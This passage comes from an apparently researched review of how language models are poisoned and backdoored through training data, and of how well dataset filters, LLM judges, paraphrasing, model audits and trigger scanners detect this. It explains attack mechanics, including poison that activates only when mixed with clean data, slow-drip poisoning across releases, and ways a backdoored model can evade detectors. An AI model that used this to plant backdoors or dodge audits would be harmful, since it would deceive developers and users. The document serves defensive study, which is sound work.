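The same regression can also account for the other two results. Once there is plenty of matching clean data, the last term vanishes and L = 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned samples. This is roughly the situation in pretraining, where a backdoor's trigger is absent from billions of tokens of ordinary text. If the poison has no trigger, *g* drops out of the sum and the minimum is at

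*t*/θ = n_p/(n_p + a + q·n_c)

For a large dataset with q = 1, this is the poison rate. Clarke and colleagues don't make this last calculation, but it fits Draganov's finding that 40% poison had the same effect in datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 samples. It would also explain why those samples work without clean data. The samples answer ordinary instructions, so a habit tied to the task does show up in conversation.

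The outcome may therefore depend on the number of poisoned examples, their share of the dataset, or a mixture of the two, according to the kind of poison and clean data. This account is rough because a linear model with two features leaves out nearly everything about a language model.

### What the regression doesn't explain

According to the formula, poison alone can never raise L above a/(a + c), or about 0.03 with these constants. But it did in Gemma 3 4B, whose highest rate of German answers averaged 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, 76% with 100,000, and 100% with 200,000. Clean data was needed only at intermediate doses, although for Qwen3-8B those ranged from about 500 lists to more than 100,000.

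Adding more samples of both kinds should also always raise L. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists led to misaligned answers 70% of the time, while training on 150,000 of each did so only 26% of the time. With the constants above, L would be 0.75 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

The regression also leaves out batch size. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, students never answered in German when batches held 64 samples or fewer. They started to at about the size where the average batch contained one poisoned list. At a fixed batch size, doubling the clean data to 200,000 lists nearly removed the effect, so enough clean data can dilute even this kind of poison. With 1,500 poisoned lists, though, the backdoor still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

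The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's weights to reduce its errors, made an even bigger difference, though the formula has no term for it. Gemma learned the backdoor with AdamW, which most developers use for language models, but never with plain gradient descent.

### Why a test of one file can mislead

A developer might fine-tune a small model on a downloaded file and question the model before adding the file to a larger mixture. With the 5,000 poisoned lists, this test would find nothing, even if the developer knew the trigger. The same file could then create a backdoor when the developer merged it with an honest collection of number lists, though neither file creates one by itself. Reading the samples wouldn't help, since they are only numbers.

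Developers often merge fine-tuning datasets, so they would do better to test the mixture they intend to train on. They still won't know the trigger, but approximate guesses can sometimes help. In the reward-hacking experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time to a prompt that resembled the trigger, compared with 5.0% for the original model. In the German experiment, however, other names didn't trigger the behavior at all.

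The attacker also has a problem, because the attack depends on the victim to supply clean data of the right kind. If the attacker includes that data in the file, the file becomes testable again.

The effect could also arise by accident. Some developers train one student model on the outputs of several specialised teacher models. If the teacher for legal questions had an unwanted trait, the legal subject could act as the trigger and the other teachers' answers as the clean data. Tests on other subjects would miss the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source of each sample before mixing, but they haven't tested this, and a subject can't be removed in the same way.

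These results all come from experiments on two small language models and an image classifier, using poison that the researchers made themselves. They haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

### How general quality declines

Another mathematical model concerns a different effect of poison, the damage to a model's general ability. In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan published *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, for which they trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing gibberish or language-switching poison. They compared each with a clean baseline on ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of tokens, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

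Δ ≈ C·ε^a

C is a constant, and the power a (unrelated to the a in the regression) describes how fast the damage grows. Smooth theory gives a = 2. A fully trained clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where its error rises in every direction. Take a single parameter *x* with a clean error of ½*hx*², where *h* is the steepness of the valley, and let the poison pull on *x* with a force *k*. For a small ε, the two balance at *x* ≈ ε*k*/*h*, and the error on clean text has risen by

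½*h*(ε*k*/*h*)² = ε²*k*²/2*h*

Doubling the amount of poison moves the model's parameters twice as far from their clean values and raises its error by four times as much. Halder and colleagues prove that this generally holds for any number of parameters, as long as the error changes smoothly and the clean model is at a minimum of that error.

Their trained models didn't follow the rule. The power was not a whole number, and it changed during training. It started near 1 in models of all sizes, then fell in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. A power below 2 makes small doses more harmful than the smooth theory suggests. If 1% poison raises perplexity by 1%, 0.1% poison should raise it by 0.01% when the power is 2, but by 0.1% when it is 1.

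The proposed explanation is that models learn a lot from rare samples. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of any sample to a cut-off τ. Raising the cut-off lets it learn more from rare clean samples, so its error shrinks like τ^(−β), but it also lets the poison pull harder, like ε·τ^γ. The positive numbers β and γ set how quickly each changes. The best compromise is roughly where the two are equal, at τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The damage goes with the square of the error there:

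Δ ∝ ε^(2β/(β+γ))

With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, the power is about 1.3. If rare samples matter little, β is very large and the power returns to 2. The researchers argue that the length of a real training run acts as the cut-off, because the model learns some things so slowly that training ends before it has learned them.

A simplified version of the model has an exact solution, in which the power also depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one case, the power was 0.5 with limited data and 1 with ample data, and simulations confirmed this. Extending the simplified version to language models is much less certain. It assumes that training stops at about the point where the two errors balance, and the main evidence for the required structure comes from one model with 168 million parameters.

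None of this predicts how easily a model learns a backdoor or a slanted opinion. Halder and colleagues evaluated their models on poisoned text, but their curves cover only the clean text. Zhang's gibberish backdoor showed that an attack can succeed completely with almost no damage to ordinary answers. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than most studies of attacks.

### Steady rises and thresholds

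A model's general quality gets steadily worse as the poison rate rises. Openly slanted opinions seem to become more common fairly steadily at first and then level off, as in Yan's experiment about Joe Biden.

With backdoors, the effect looks more like a threshold. The table shows the German answers of Qwen3-8B when trained on 100,000 clean lists and different numbers of poisoned ones, next to the values of L for the constants used above.

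| Poisoned lists | Answers in German | L |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 0.21 |
| 500 | 18.0% | 0.25 |
| 650 | 32.7% | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 70.0% | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 72.0% | 0.76 |

L rises smoothly, while the share of answers in German goes from 0% to 70% and then hardly changes. The two columns are consistent, because the formula requires only that German answers become more common as L rises. They suggest that a model can lean towards a behaviour for some time before anyone sees it.

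Measurements of the students' internal activity support this. Clarke and colleagues measured how far an explicit instruction to speak German shifts the original model's activity near its final layer. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists still answered in English, but its activity had moved about 14% of that distance on prompts with the trigger name and 7% on prompts with other names. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the activity had moved about 82% of the distance when the name was present. These are only two students, but the first had changed in a way its answers didn't reveal.

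The test can make a gradual change look sudden. A language detector counts each answer as German or not, and a run of 50 answers will usually include no example of a behaviour that occurs once in 200. The model's output probabilities are a more sensitive measure, and Graf and colleagues used them to detect shifts in brand preference at very small doses. An auditor looking for a small dose should probably measure these probabilities where the model's developer makes them available.

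### Drift over successive releases

None of the experiments described so far followed a dataset through successive releases, so they did not measure the "slow-drip" poisoning that Vectra AI describes. Their results allow some guesses about it.

Suppose someone adds another 100 poisoned lists to each release of a collection that also contains 100,000 clean ones. Going by the table, models trained on the first four releases would behave normally, and the backdoor would appear with the fifth. A developer who tested those four would see no change and have no warning of the backdoor.

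A backdoor could also emerge as clean data is added to poisoned data. The first release might contain nothing but 5,000 poisoned lists, and honest contributors might add clean lists over the following year. The backdoor would then emerge in a release to which nobody had added any poison, and a maintainer who checked only the new samples would find nothing wrong. Clean lists should weaken a slant that has no trigger, because they lower the poisoned share.

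Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by fine-tuning fresh copies of a small model on each release, with the same settings and test questions. They would need several copies per release because results near a threshold vary a lot. In one set of three runs with 500 poisoned lists, one student reached 30% German answers and the other two never used German.

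## Tests of dataset checks and model audits

Fendley and colleagues separately measure how hard poison is to detect in the dataset and in the trained model, because it can be easy to find in one and hard to find in the other. A strange trigger word stands out in the data, but its effect stays hidden in ordinary use. The preferences that Phantom Transfer gives a model are hard to see in the data but easier to elicit from the model. A check that works well on one of these attacks may therefore be useless against the other.

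### Reading a random sample

The simplest dataset audit is to read some of the data. If a share *f* of the documents is poisoned, a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one poisoned document with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The largest corpus in Souly's experiments had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. With 250 poisoned documents among them, *f* is roughly one in a million. Someone who read 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3.1 million, which would take 25 years of full-time work at a minute per document.

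Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that reading some of the samples can help find poisoned ones. If 250 of 52,000 samples are poisoned, reading about 620 gives a 95% chance of seeing one. If only 26 are poisoned, the same chance requires reading about 5,700. In Yan's experiment, 26 poisoned samples turned a quarter of a model's answers about Joe Biden negative.

All of this assumes that readers recognise poison when they see it. If they recognise only one poisoned sample in ten, they have to read ten times as many samples, or about 6,200 instead of 620. Every sample in Phantom Transfer's main datasets is poisoned, but the first one a reader sees may be only a three-word definition of an API. The samples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues themselves, who did not test whether other readers would notice a pattern.

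### How automated filters work

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. If a word makes up 0.1% of the suspect dataset and 0.01% of the trusted one, its ratio is 10. The filter removes every sample that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset.

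They also used the language model GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. It read up to 1,000 samples, described any suspicious theme it found, and checked every sample against that description.

Each filter also had a version that used information no real defender would have. In these versions, the word filter compared the poisoned dataset with a clean copy, and the judge got a full description of the attack, including its target.

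Other filters flag samples whose meaning is unusual. They first convert each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Clustering then groups the samples and flags any odd group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the samples farthest along it, since poisoned samples may share something that clean ones lack. The team tried clustering, spectral signatures, a refinement of spectral signatures called SPECTRE, and isolation forests, which flag samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

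### What the filters caught

Draganov and colleagues first tried the filters on known attacks. In one crude backdoor, every poisoned sample contained the same unusual word. The word filter and the judge each flagged every poisoned sample without special information. The word filter flagged no clean samples, while the judge wrongly flagged 6% of them.

When given special information, both filters also caught every sample in Betley's dataset of harmless-looking details from Adolf Hitler's life. In Betley's dataset about Israeli dishes, the word filter missed all the poison, but the judge caught all of it. In another test, the poisoned samples hid the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies. When given the code, GPT-5 flagged all 1,035 poisoned samples and none of 1,035 ordinary ones.

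A good judge can therefore find even disguised poison if someone explains the disguise, but this didn't work for Phantom Transfer. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that each filter flagged, as a range over the four targets. The last column shows how often models named the target after training on the data left after filtering, averaged over four student models and four targets.

| Treatment of the dataset | Poisoned samples flagged | Models name the target |
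|---|---|---|
| Remove a random tenth | – | 55.7% |
| Word filter | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Word filter with clean version | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
| Judge | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| Judge told about the attack | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrase every answer | – | 35.9% |

Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time.

No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, which is about the false-alarm rate on clean data. On a clean dataset of brief answers, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the ordinary judge flagged 7.8%, a larger share than the judge flagged in any poisoned dataset.

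The informed judge did find some real traces. The samples it removed from the pro-UK dataset included a list of party supplies with "bin liners" on it and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love". But removing such samples made little difference.

The test was harder for the judge because the team had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard any sample that seemed to favour the target when building the datasets. An attacker could filter samples the same way with any publicly available judge. A developer with a stronger or private judge might do better, though nobody has shown that it would be enough.

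The results for individual models are also noisy. OLMo 2 named Stalin 2% of the time when trained on the full pro-Stalin dataset and 35% of the time when trained on a random 90% of it. Across all the models, removing a random tenth of the data apparently raised the average from 50.7% to 55.7%. Differences of a few points between filters therefore mean little, and only paraphrasing had an effect clearly larger than the noise.

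### Outliers in a dataset with no clean samples

The four embedding filters did no better. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini named the target 50% to 63% of the time on average, depending on the filter, compared with 60% after random removal. This is weak evidence of how well the filters work in general, because they rely on poisoned samples standing out from a clean majority, and these datasets had no clean samples. The filters might still help against a few hundred unusual poisoned samples in a large, otherwise clean dataset.

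Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on the poisoned samples, which a real defender could not do without already having identified the attack. The classifier labelled each sample as clean or as favouring one of the four targets. It was right 30% to 40% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for guessing. When GPT-4.1 Mini was trained on only the samples labelled clean, it never named Stalin, the target whose samples the classifier recognised best, but it still named Reagan 56% of the time and the other two targets about a third of the time. Some of the decline in these rates may come from having less training data, because the classifier left only 4,266 samples in the pro-UK dataset.

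A classifier this weak is a poor filter for single samples, but it might be good enough to judge a whole dataset. If it labeled 20% of clean samples and 25% of pro-Reagan samples as "Reagan", it would label about 400 of 2,000 samples in a clean dataset and 500 in a poisoned one, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 40. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites another group's method that uses a similar idea. The method looks for hidden signals in a model's internal representations, averaged over a whole dataset.

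### Paraphrasing everything

Paraphrasing appears to be more useful than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call its effect marginal. Compared with random removal, it lowered the rate at which models named the target in 15 of 16 combinations of model and target, and it cut the average rate by about a third. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan 24% of the time instead of 78%. In the one exception, the same model named the UK 52% of the time instead of 36%.

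The answers in these datasets were often too short for paraphrasing to change much. For example, "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte". Paraphrasing might remove more of the original teacher's preference from longer answers, but those answers can also contain more of it to begin with.

Paraphrasing can also pass on the preferences of the model that does the rewriting. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) reports that student models picked up a preference from faithful paraphrases written by a model that had it. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 points when the text contradicted the preference. The paraphrasing model and the student were always the same model, so the effect may be weaker between different models. A curator should probably test the rewriting model for unwanted preferences before using it on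 a whole dataset.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

The exact way to find which samples caused a model's odd behaviour is to retrain the model without each sample in turn and see what changes, but doing this 52,000 times would take far too much compute. A common approximation calculates how training on each sample would change the model's parameters, then scores the sample by how much that change makes the odd answer more likely. The samples with the highest scores are the suspected causes.

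Tracing a behaviour to individual samples should work best when only a few are responsible. A hidden preference may instead come from tiny contributions by nearly all of them. If 10,000 samples each push the model equally towards owls, deleting 100 leaves 99% of the effect. The auditor must also choose which behaviour to trace. The scores that Aden-Ali and colleagues used to select samples could rank a dataset's samples by how strongly each favours owls, but only once an auditor has thought to check for a preference for owls.

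Finding the responsible dataset is easier than finding the responsible samples. A developer who has mixed 16 datasets can train a model on each half, see which half produces the behaviour, and divide that half again. If only one dataset is poisoned, this takes four rounds. The method can fail for poison that acts only in a mixture, because dividing the data may separate the poison from the clean samples it depends on.

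### Questioning the trained model

Draganov and colleagues also audited models trained on the pro-Reagan dataset. They asked each model four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and who it was loyal to, and used GPT-5 to judge from the answers whether something was wrong with the model. They repeated the test on models trained on the version with a trigger. These models were meant to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The table gives the share of tests in which GPT-5 flagged a problem.

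| Model | Preference without a trigger | Preference with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean control | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions always raised suspicion when the preference had no trigger, but rarely did when it had one, except in Gemma 3. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so a backdoor that worked as intended should have stayed hidden.

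The 100% result is less impressive than it looks, since GPT-5 often flagged a problem without identifying it. It correctly described the problem as slanted sentiment in 60% of tests of Gemma 3 but never for OLMo 2, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of tests of any model. The paper describes the control only as an unpoisoned Gemma 3. If this was the original chat model and not one trained on clean, brief answers, the poisoned models' curt style could have led GPT-5 to flag some of them. The questions also suit this attack, which gives models favourites, and might be much less effective at revealing a subtler slant.

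The team also tried writing the first words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model finish it. For the preference without a trigger, this raised suspicion in every test of OLMo 2 but in only 60% of tests of Gemma 3, compared with 40% for the control. The team couldn't use this method on the GPT models because users can't start those models' answers.

Automated red-teaming did worst. The team used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the conversation. On a scale of 0 to 10 for whether a model needed attention, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, compared with 6.4 for the clean one. Asking Petri to look for favouritism didn't help much, and the tool was no better at finding the backdoor. When Petri is searching for dangerous secrets, its questions may be unlikely to cover presidents.

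Auditors should also expect answers close to the target. In the test where GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time, it named some form of Christianity 88% of the time. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly finds that a teacher model's hidden trait can shift a student model towards different traits, so testing only for the expected trait can miss an effect.

### Comparing the model with clean copies

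An auditor who doesn't know what to ask a suspect model can compare it with several clean baselines. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes such a test, which uses 30 "placebo" students trained on data without any hidden trait. The test checks the probability that the suspect gives to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and finds the token whose probability is most unusually high compared with the placebos. The suspect fails if this excess is larger than almost any seen among the placebos.

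The test was tried on 60 students with a trait and on the placebos. A random student with a trait had a more extreme score than a random placebo 99.9% of the time. At the threshold the researchers chose, the test wrongly flagged 6.7% of the placebos. The test worked even when the trait had transferred very weakly, and for traits that checks of the data before training had missed. But each trait was a preference for one word, so the test might miss a slant spread over many words, where no single word stands out.

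The main requirement is the clean copies, which need a trusted dataset of a similar kind. The computing is manageable for a small model. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned each of their open models in about an hour on one high-end processor, so 30 placebos would take around 30 hours.

An ordinary exam can reveal a difference if there is a clean copy of the dataset to compare with. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, after training on Gemma's clean brief answers, but only 23% to 36% after training on Gemma's four poisoned datasets. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers, with scores of 70% for the clean data and 56% to 63% for the poisoned data. A low score doesn't prove poisoning, because careless answers in the training data could have the same effect.

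### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has the model from before fine-tuning can directly examine what changed inside it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and recorded the internal activity for the first five tokens of each text. The average difference in activity between the two versions is a direction in the model's internal space.

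They interpreted this direction in two ways. They converted it into a list of related words. They also added an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered ordinary questions, which made the model write text similar to its training data. For instance, a model trained on risky financial advice started talking about high-growth stocks.

GPT-5 then had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. With these clues and five questions to both versions of the model, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. With 50 questions but no clues, it identified the subject for only 39%. One of the 33 was a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and GPT-5 recognised this from the clues alone.

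The method works much less well on mixed data. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of web text, GPT-5 mostly failed. Even a tenth as much web text weakened the traces. Broad fine-tuning for chat left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. They think that if every training sample comes from a cat lover, for example, the model learns to represent cats whatever the input is.

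A developer could therefore apply this method to a downloaded dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone, but this would miss poison that acts only when mixed with other data. Testing the whole mixture would blur the traces. Draganov and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison as a next step against Phantom Transfer, but they haven't tried it.

### A trait shared by several datasets

Egan and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to find and remove an unknown preference. Their method is for developers who have several datasets written by the same teacher. It fine-tunes a copy of one model on each dataset and records how each copy's parameters change. The datasets teach different skills, so the changes vary, but the teacher's hidden preference should change every copy in about the same way.

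Averaging the changes isn't enough, because the skills have much larger effects than the preference. Suppose three datasets move the model by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of some skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the preference. The averages are 5 and 1, so the skill dominates. The method divides each average by its variance, which is 6 for the skill and about 0.0067 for the preference:

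skill: 5 / 6 ≈ 0.8

preference: 1 / 0.0067 ≈ 150

The preference now dominates. The full method does this for all directions at once by multiplying the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the changes vary together.

Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number sequences, mathematics and news summaries, all written by a teacher with a favourite animal. They calculated the direction from nine of the tasks and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. The preference fell to its original level with almost no loss of skill. When they greatly amplified the direction instead, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the hidden preference to an auditor.

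This works better than any method that examined only the data, but all the tests used one model with seven billion parameters, trained with LoRA, and the teacher was a copy of the same model. The researchers haven't tested it on backdoors or Phantom Transfer. The calculation always produces some direction, so an auditor still has to check whether that direction corresponds to a real preference.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

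A user who downloads a finished model may have neither its training data nor a clean copy, and malware scanners don't detect learned backdoors, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

The company's researchers built a scanner for this situation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned samples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many of these continuations closely copy poisoned samples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests each as a possible trigger.

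Three signs suggest that a phrase is a trigger. The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would normally write. The scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hateful sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

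False alarms matter for a site that wants to scan every upload. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would find 88 of the 100 backdoors and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker could make such activations less likely by training the model to ignore inexact triggers. Someone who only publishes a dataset could try the same by including examples that pair inexact triggers with normal answers.

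Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but they chose the measure in its final step to suit each backdoor. For the hateful sentence, they checked whether the answers to different prompts became similar, and for the insecure code they ran a vulnerability scanner. Both checks might miss a trigger that made a model slightly more favourable to one company. The researchers also planted nearly all the backdoors through fine-tuning, so it isn't clear that a model would leak 250 documents scattered through its pretraining data.

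### Triggers that are subjects, not strings

Some backdoors are triggered by a subject or an attitude, so there is no fixed phrase to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for these backdoors by training a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models many new prompts and see where their activity differs most.

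One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. In a test on 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter stood out the most, even though it didn't express the obsession that triggered the backdoor. Prompts about being obsessed with other fictional worlds stood out too. An auditor could guess the trigger from related prompts like these. In all eight backdoored models tested, the prompts related to the trigger ranked higher than chance would predict.

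The method is much weaker for a random string of characters, because no other text is similar to it in meaning. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which works best on fixed strings. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poison, so Microsoft's scanner might have missed that backdoor.

They considered an attacker who trains the backdoored model to resemble the trusted one internally. This pushed the Harry Potter group as far down as 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. When the training put less emphasis on resemblance, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, a tradeoff some attackers might accept. An attacker who only publishes a dataset can't do this, because the victim controls the training.

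Their results have other limits. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters. A language model wrote the test prompts and rated their relevance, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also can't find a slant that appears in ordinary conversations, because the trusted model would learn to imitate it.

### Removing a backdoor after finding it

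A known trigger is easy to recognise inside a model but may still be hard to disable. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified these prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the behaviour. Other features, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could be used to suppress it.

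A backdoor may also use some of the same parts of a model as its normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. They compared the ten attention heads (small components of the model) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were in both groups. Removing the shared heads could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language, and an auditor looking for a component used only by the backdoor might find nothing.

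### Poison made by the people testing for it

One objection to nearly all these results is that the researchers planted the poison themselves, often in datasets that contained nothing else. The wholly poisoned dataset in Phantom Transfer is realistic in one respect, since an attacker who publishes a dataset can poison all of it. The team also tested a version of the attack that used a trigger and a half-clean dataset, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing reliably stopped it.

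A wholly poisoned dataset makes outlier filters look worse than they might on a mixed one, because they have no clean samples to compare with the poisoned ones. It also makes the trained model easier to catch, because the preference it learns is unusually strong. If a developer mixed the same samples into a much larger clean dataset, direct questions would probably raise suspicion less often, though the preference would also do less harm. Tests that compare internal activity before and after fine-tuning have the same problem, because most of their successes came from models trained on one narrow subject.

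A detector can also score too well when its developers test it on backdoors they planted themselves, because they may have built it around features that other backdoors lack. The few test models that came from elsewhere offer some reassurance. Microsoft's scanner caught both of the backdoored models that its developers had downloaded from Hugging Face, and four of Haselhorst's eight models came from other researchers. A fairer test would have one team plant the poison and another look for it without knowing the method or which models were clean.

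### Which checks to combine

For a developer about to fine-tune on a public dataset, the results support starting with a word-frequency filter and a language model as judge. Both take few resources and catch crude poison. Passing them is only weak evidence that a dataset is clean, because data poisoned with Phantom Transfer passes both, so it also matters who made the dataset and which teacher model they used.

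The results support putting most of the effort into testing the trained model. The developer could fine-tune two copies on the mixture they plan to use, one with the new dataset and one without it, then ask both the same wide range of questions and compare their answers and, where possible, the probabilities of different answers. A third copy, trained only on the new dataset, would make narrow preferences easier to identify from its internal activity. Training several copies of each would be better because single runs vary so much.

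Backdoors need separate checks. Microsoft's scanner can check for backdoors triggered by fixed strings, and Haselhorst's method can check for those triggered by subjects. Both need access to the model's internal activity, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use them. Paraphrasing the data is also worth considering where that wouldn't spoil it, because it removes most odd strings and weakened most of the hidden preferences.

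This combination could still miss the trigger version of Phantom Transfer, which got past the informed judge, paraphrasing and most direct questions, and has neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed output for Microsoft's scanner to find. Haselhorst's method might detect it, since prompts about Reagan should make the suspect model's internal activity differ from the imitation's, but nobody has reported testing this.

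## Evidence from published datasets and deployed chatbots

Researchers themselves planted nearly all the poison in these experiments and detection tests. Confirming a case outside the laboratory would require showing that an attacker deliberately put text into a public dataset, that a developer trained a released model on it, and that the model behaves differently as a result. The most prominent candidates are Poison Fountain, a protest project that generates faulty text and code, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Neither meets all three conditions, and MITRE's catalogue seems to list no real attack that began with a published dataset.

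The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence against crude attacks but weak evidence against subtle ones. If a popular model answered ordinary questions with gibberish, users would complain within hours. A slight bias or a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knew could stay hidden for years. An interviewee in Fortune (2025) worried about models that become less helpful to certain groups, which is harder to detect than a model that doesn't respond at all. If each subtle attack had a 5% chance of being discovered and publicly confirmed, the chance of no confirmed case after ten successful attacks would still be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

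Poisoning is also hard to confirm because outsiders seldom know what text a commercial model was trained on, and a developer who found poisoned data might fix the problem without disclosing it.

### Audits of what datasets contain

Many developers trained early language models on web text that nobody had described in detail. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) studies C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and attributes this lack of documentation partly to the size of the collections. It cites earlier work that found hate speech and adult content in Common Crawl.

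*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced tools for comparing many such collections by counting what each contains and searching it for particular text. The researchers found large amounts of duplicate text, personal details and toxic language, as well as leaked test questions. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, were duplicates.

An auditor has to decide what to count or search for, and a search for known problems will miss most unknown poison. Searching for abusive words or phone numbers, for example, would not find 500 mildly favourable answers about an airline. Counting names might reveal that the airline appears more often than in another corpus. But if a corpus contains a million names and one in 1,000 is unusually common for innocent reasons, the auditor has 1,000 names to investigate.

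Searching a dataset for poison works much better when the auditor knows what to look for. If a model starts praising an airline, an auditor can look up every passage that mentions it. In 2026, researchers searched public datasets for text from known sources, including anti-AI tools and Chinese state media, and found text from both. They succeeded because they already had the web addresses or the original articles, which an auditor looking for unknown poison would not have.

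### Poison Fountain

The Poison Fountain project began around the start of 2026. According to Futurism, it aims to get AI companies' crawlers to collect text that damages the models trained on it. A source told the news site The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. SC Media reports that the project was inspired by research showing how little poisoned data an attack needs, and that its supporters doubt regulation can work now that the technology is so widespread.

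The project's developer runs a web service that generates new text or code for every request. Website owners who support it can forward crawlers' requests to the service, so the crawlers collect its output instead of the site's pages.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 supposedly poisoned responses from the service, and three team members checked 322 by hand. They found false facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of the responses they checked, and found no fault in the rest.

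Language models were much worse than the human reviewers at recognising the faults. The team gave six models the same criteria and measured their agreement with the human verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the three people scored 0.92 among themselves. A curator who relied on one of these models to find such errors would probably miss many of them or discard a lot of sound text.

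Ordinary filters didn't separate the faulty documents from sound ones either. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues applied the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. For text, the pass rate ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three pipelines for web pages. Those pipelines removed text because it was formatted like technical documentation, and they treated genuine documentation in much the same way.

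Much less of the output seems to have reached a public collection. Common Crawl captured 14 documents from the service in the first six months of 2026. Ten of them were code. StarCoder2's developers take code from software repositories rather than web pages, so an attacker would have to upload it to a repository. The team also checked one independent website that had joined the project, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

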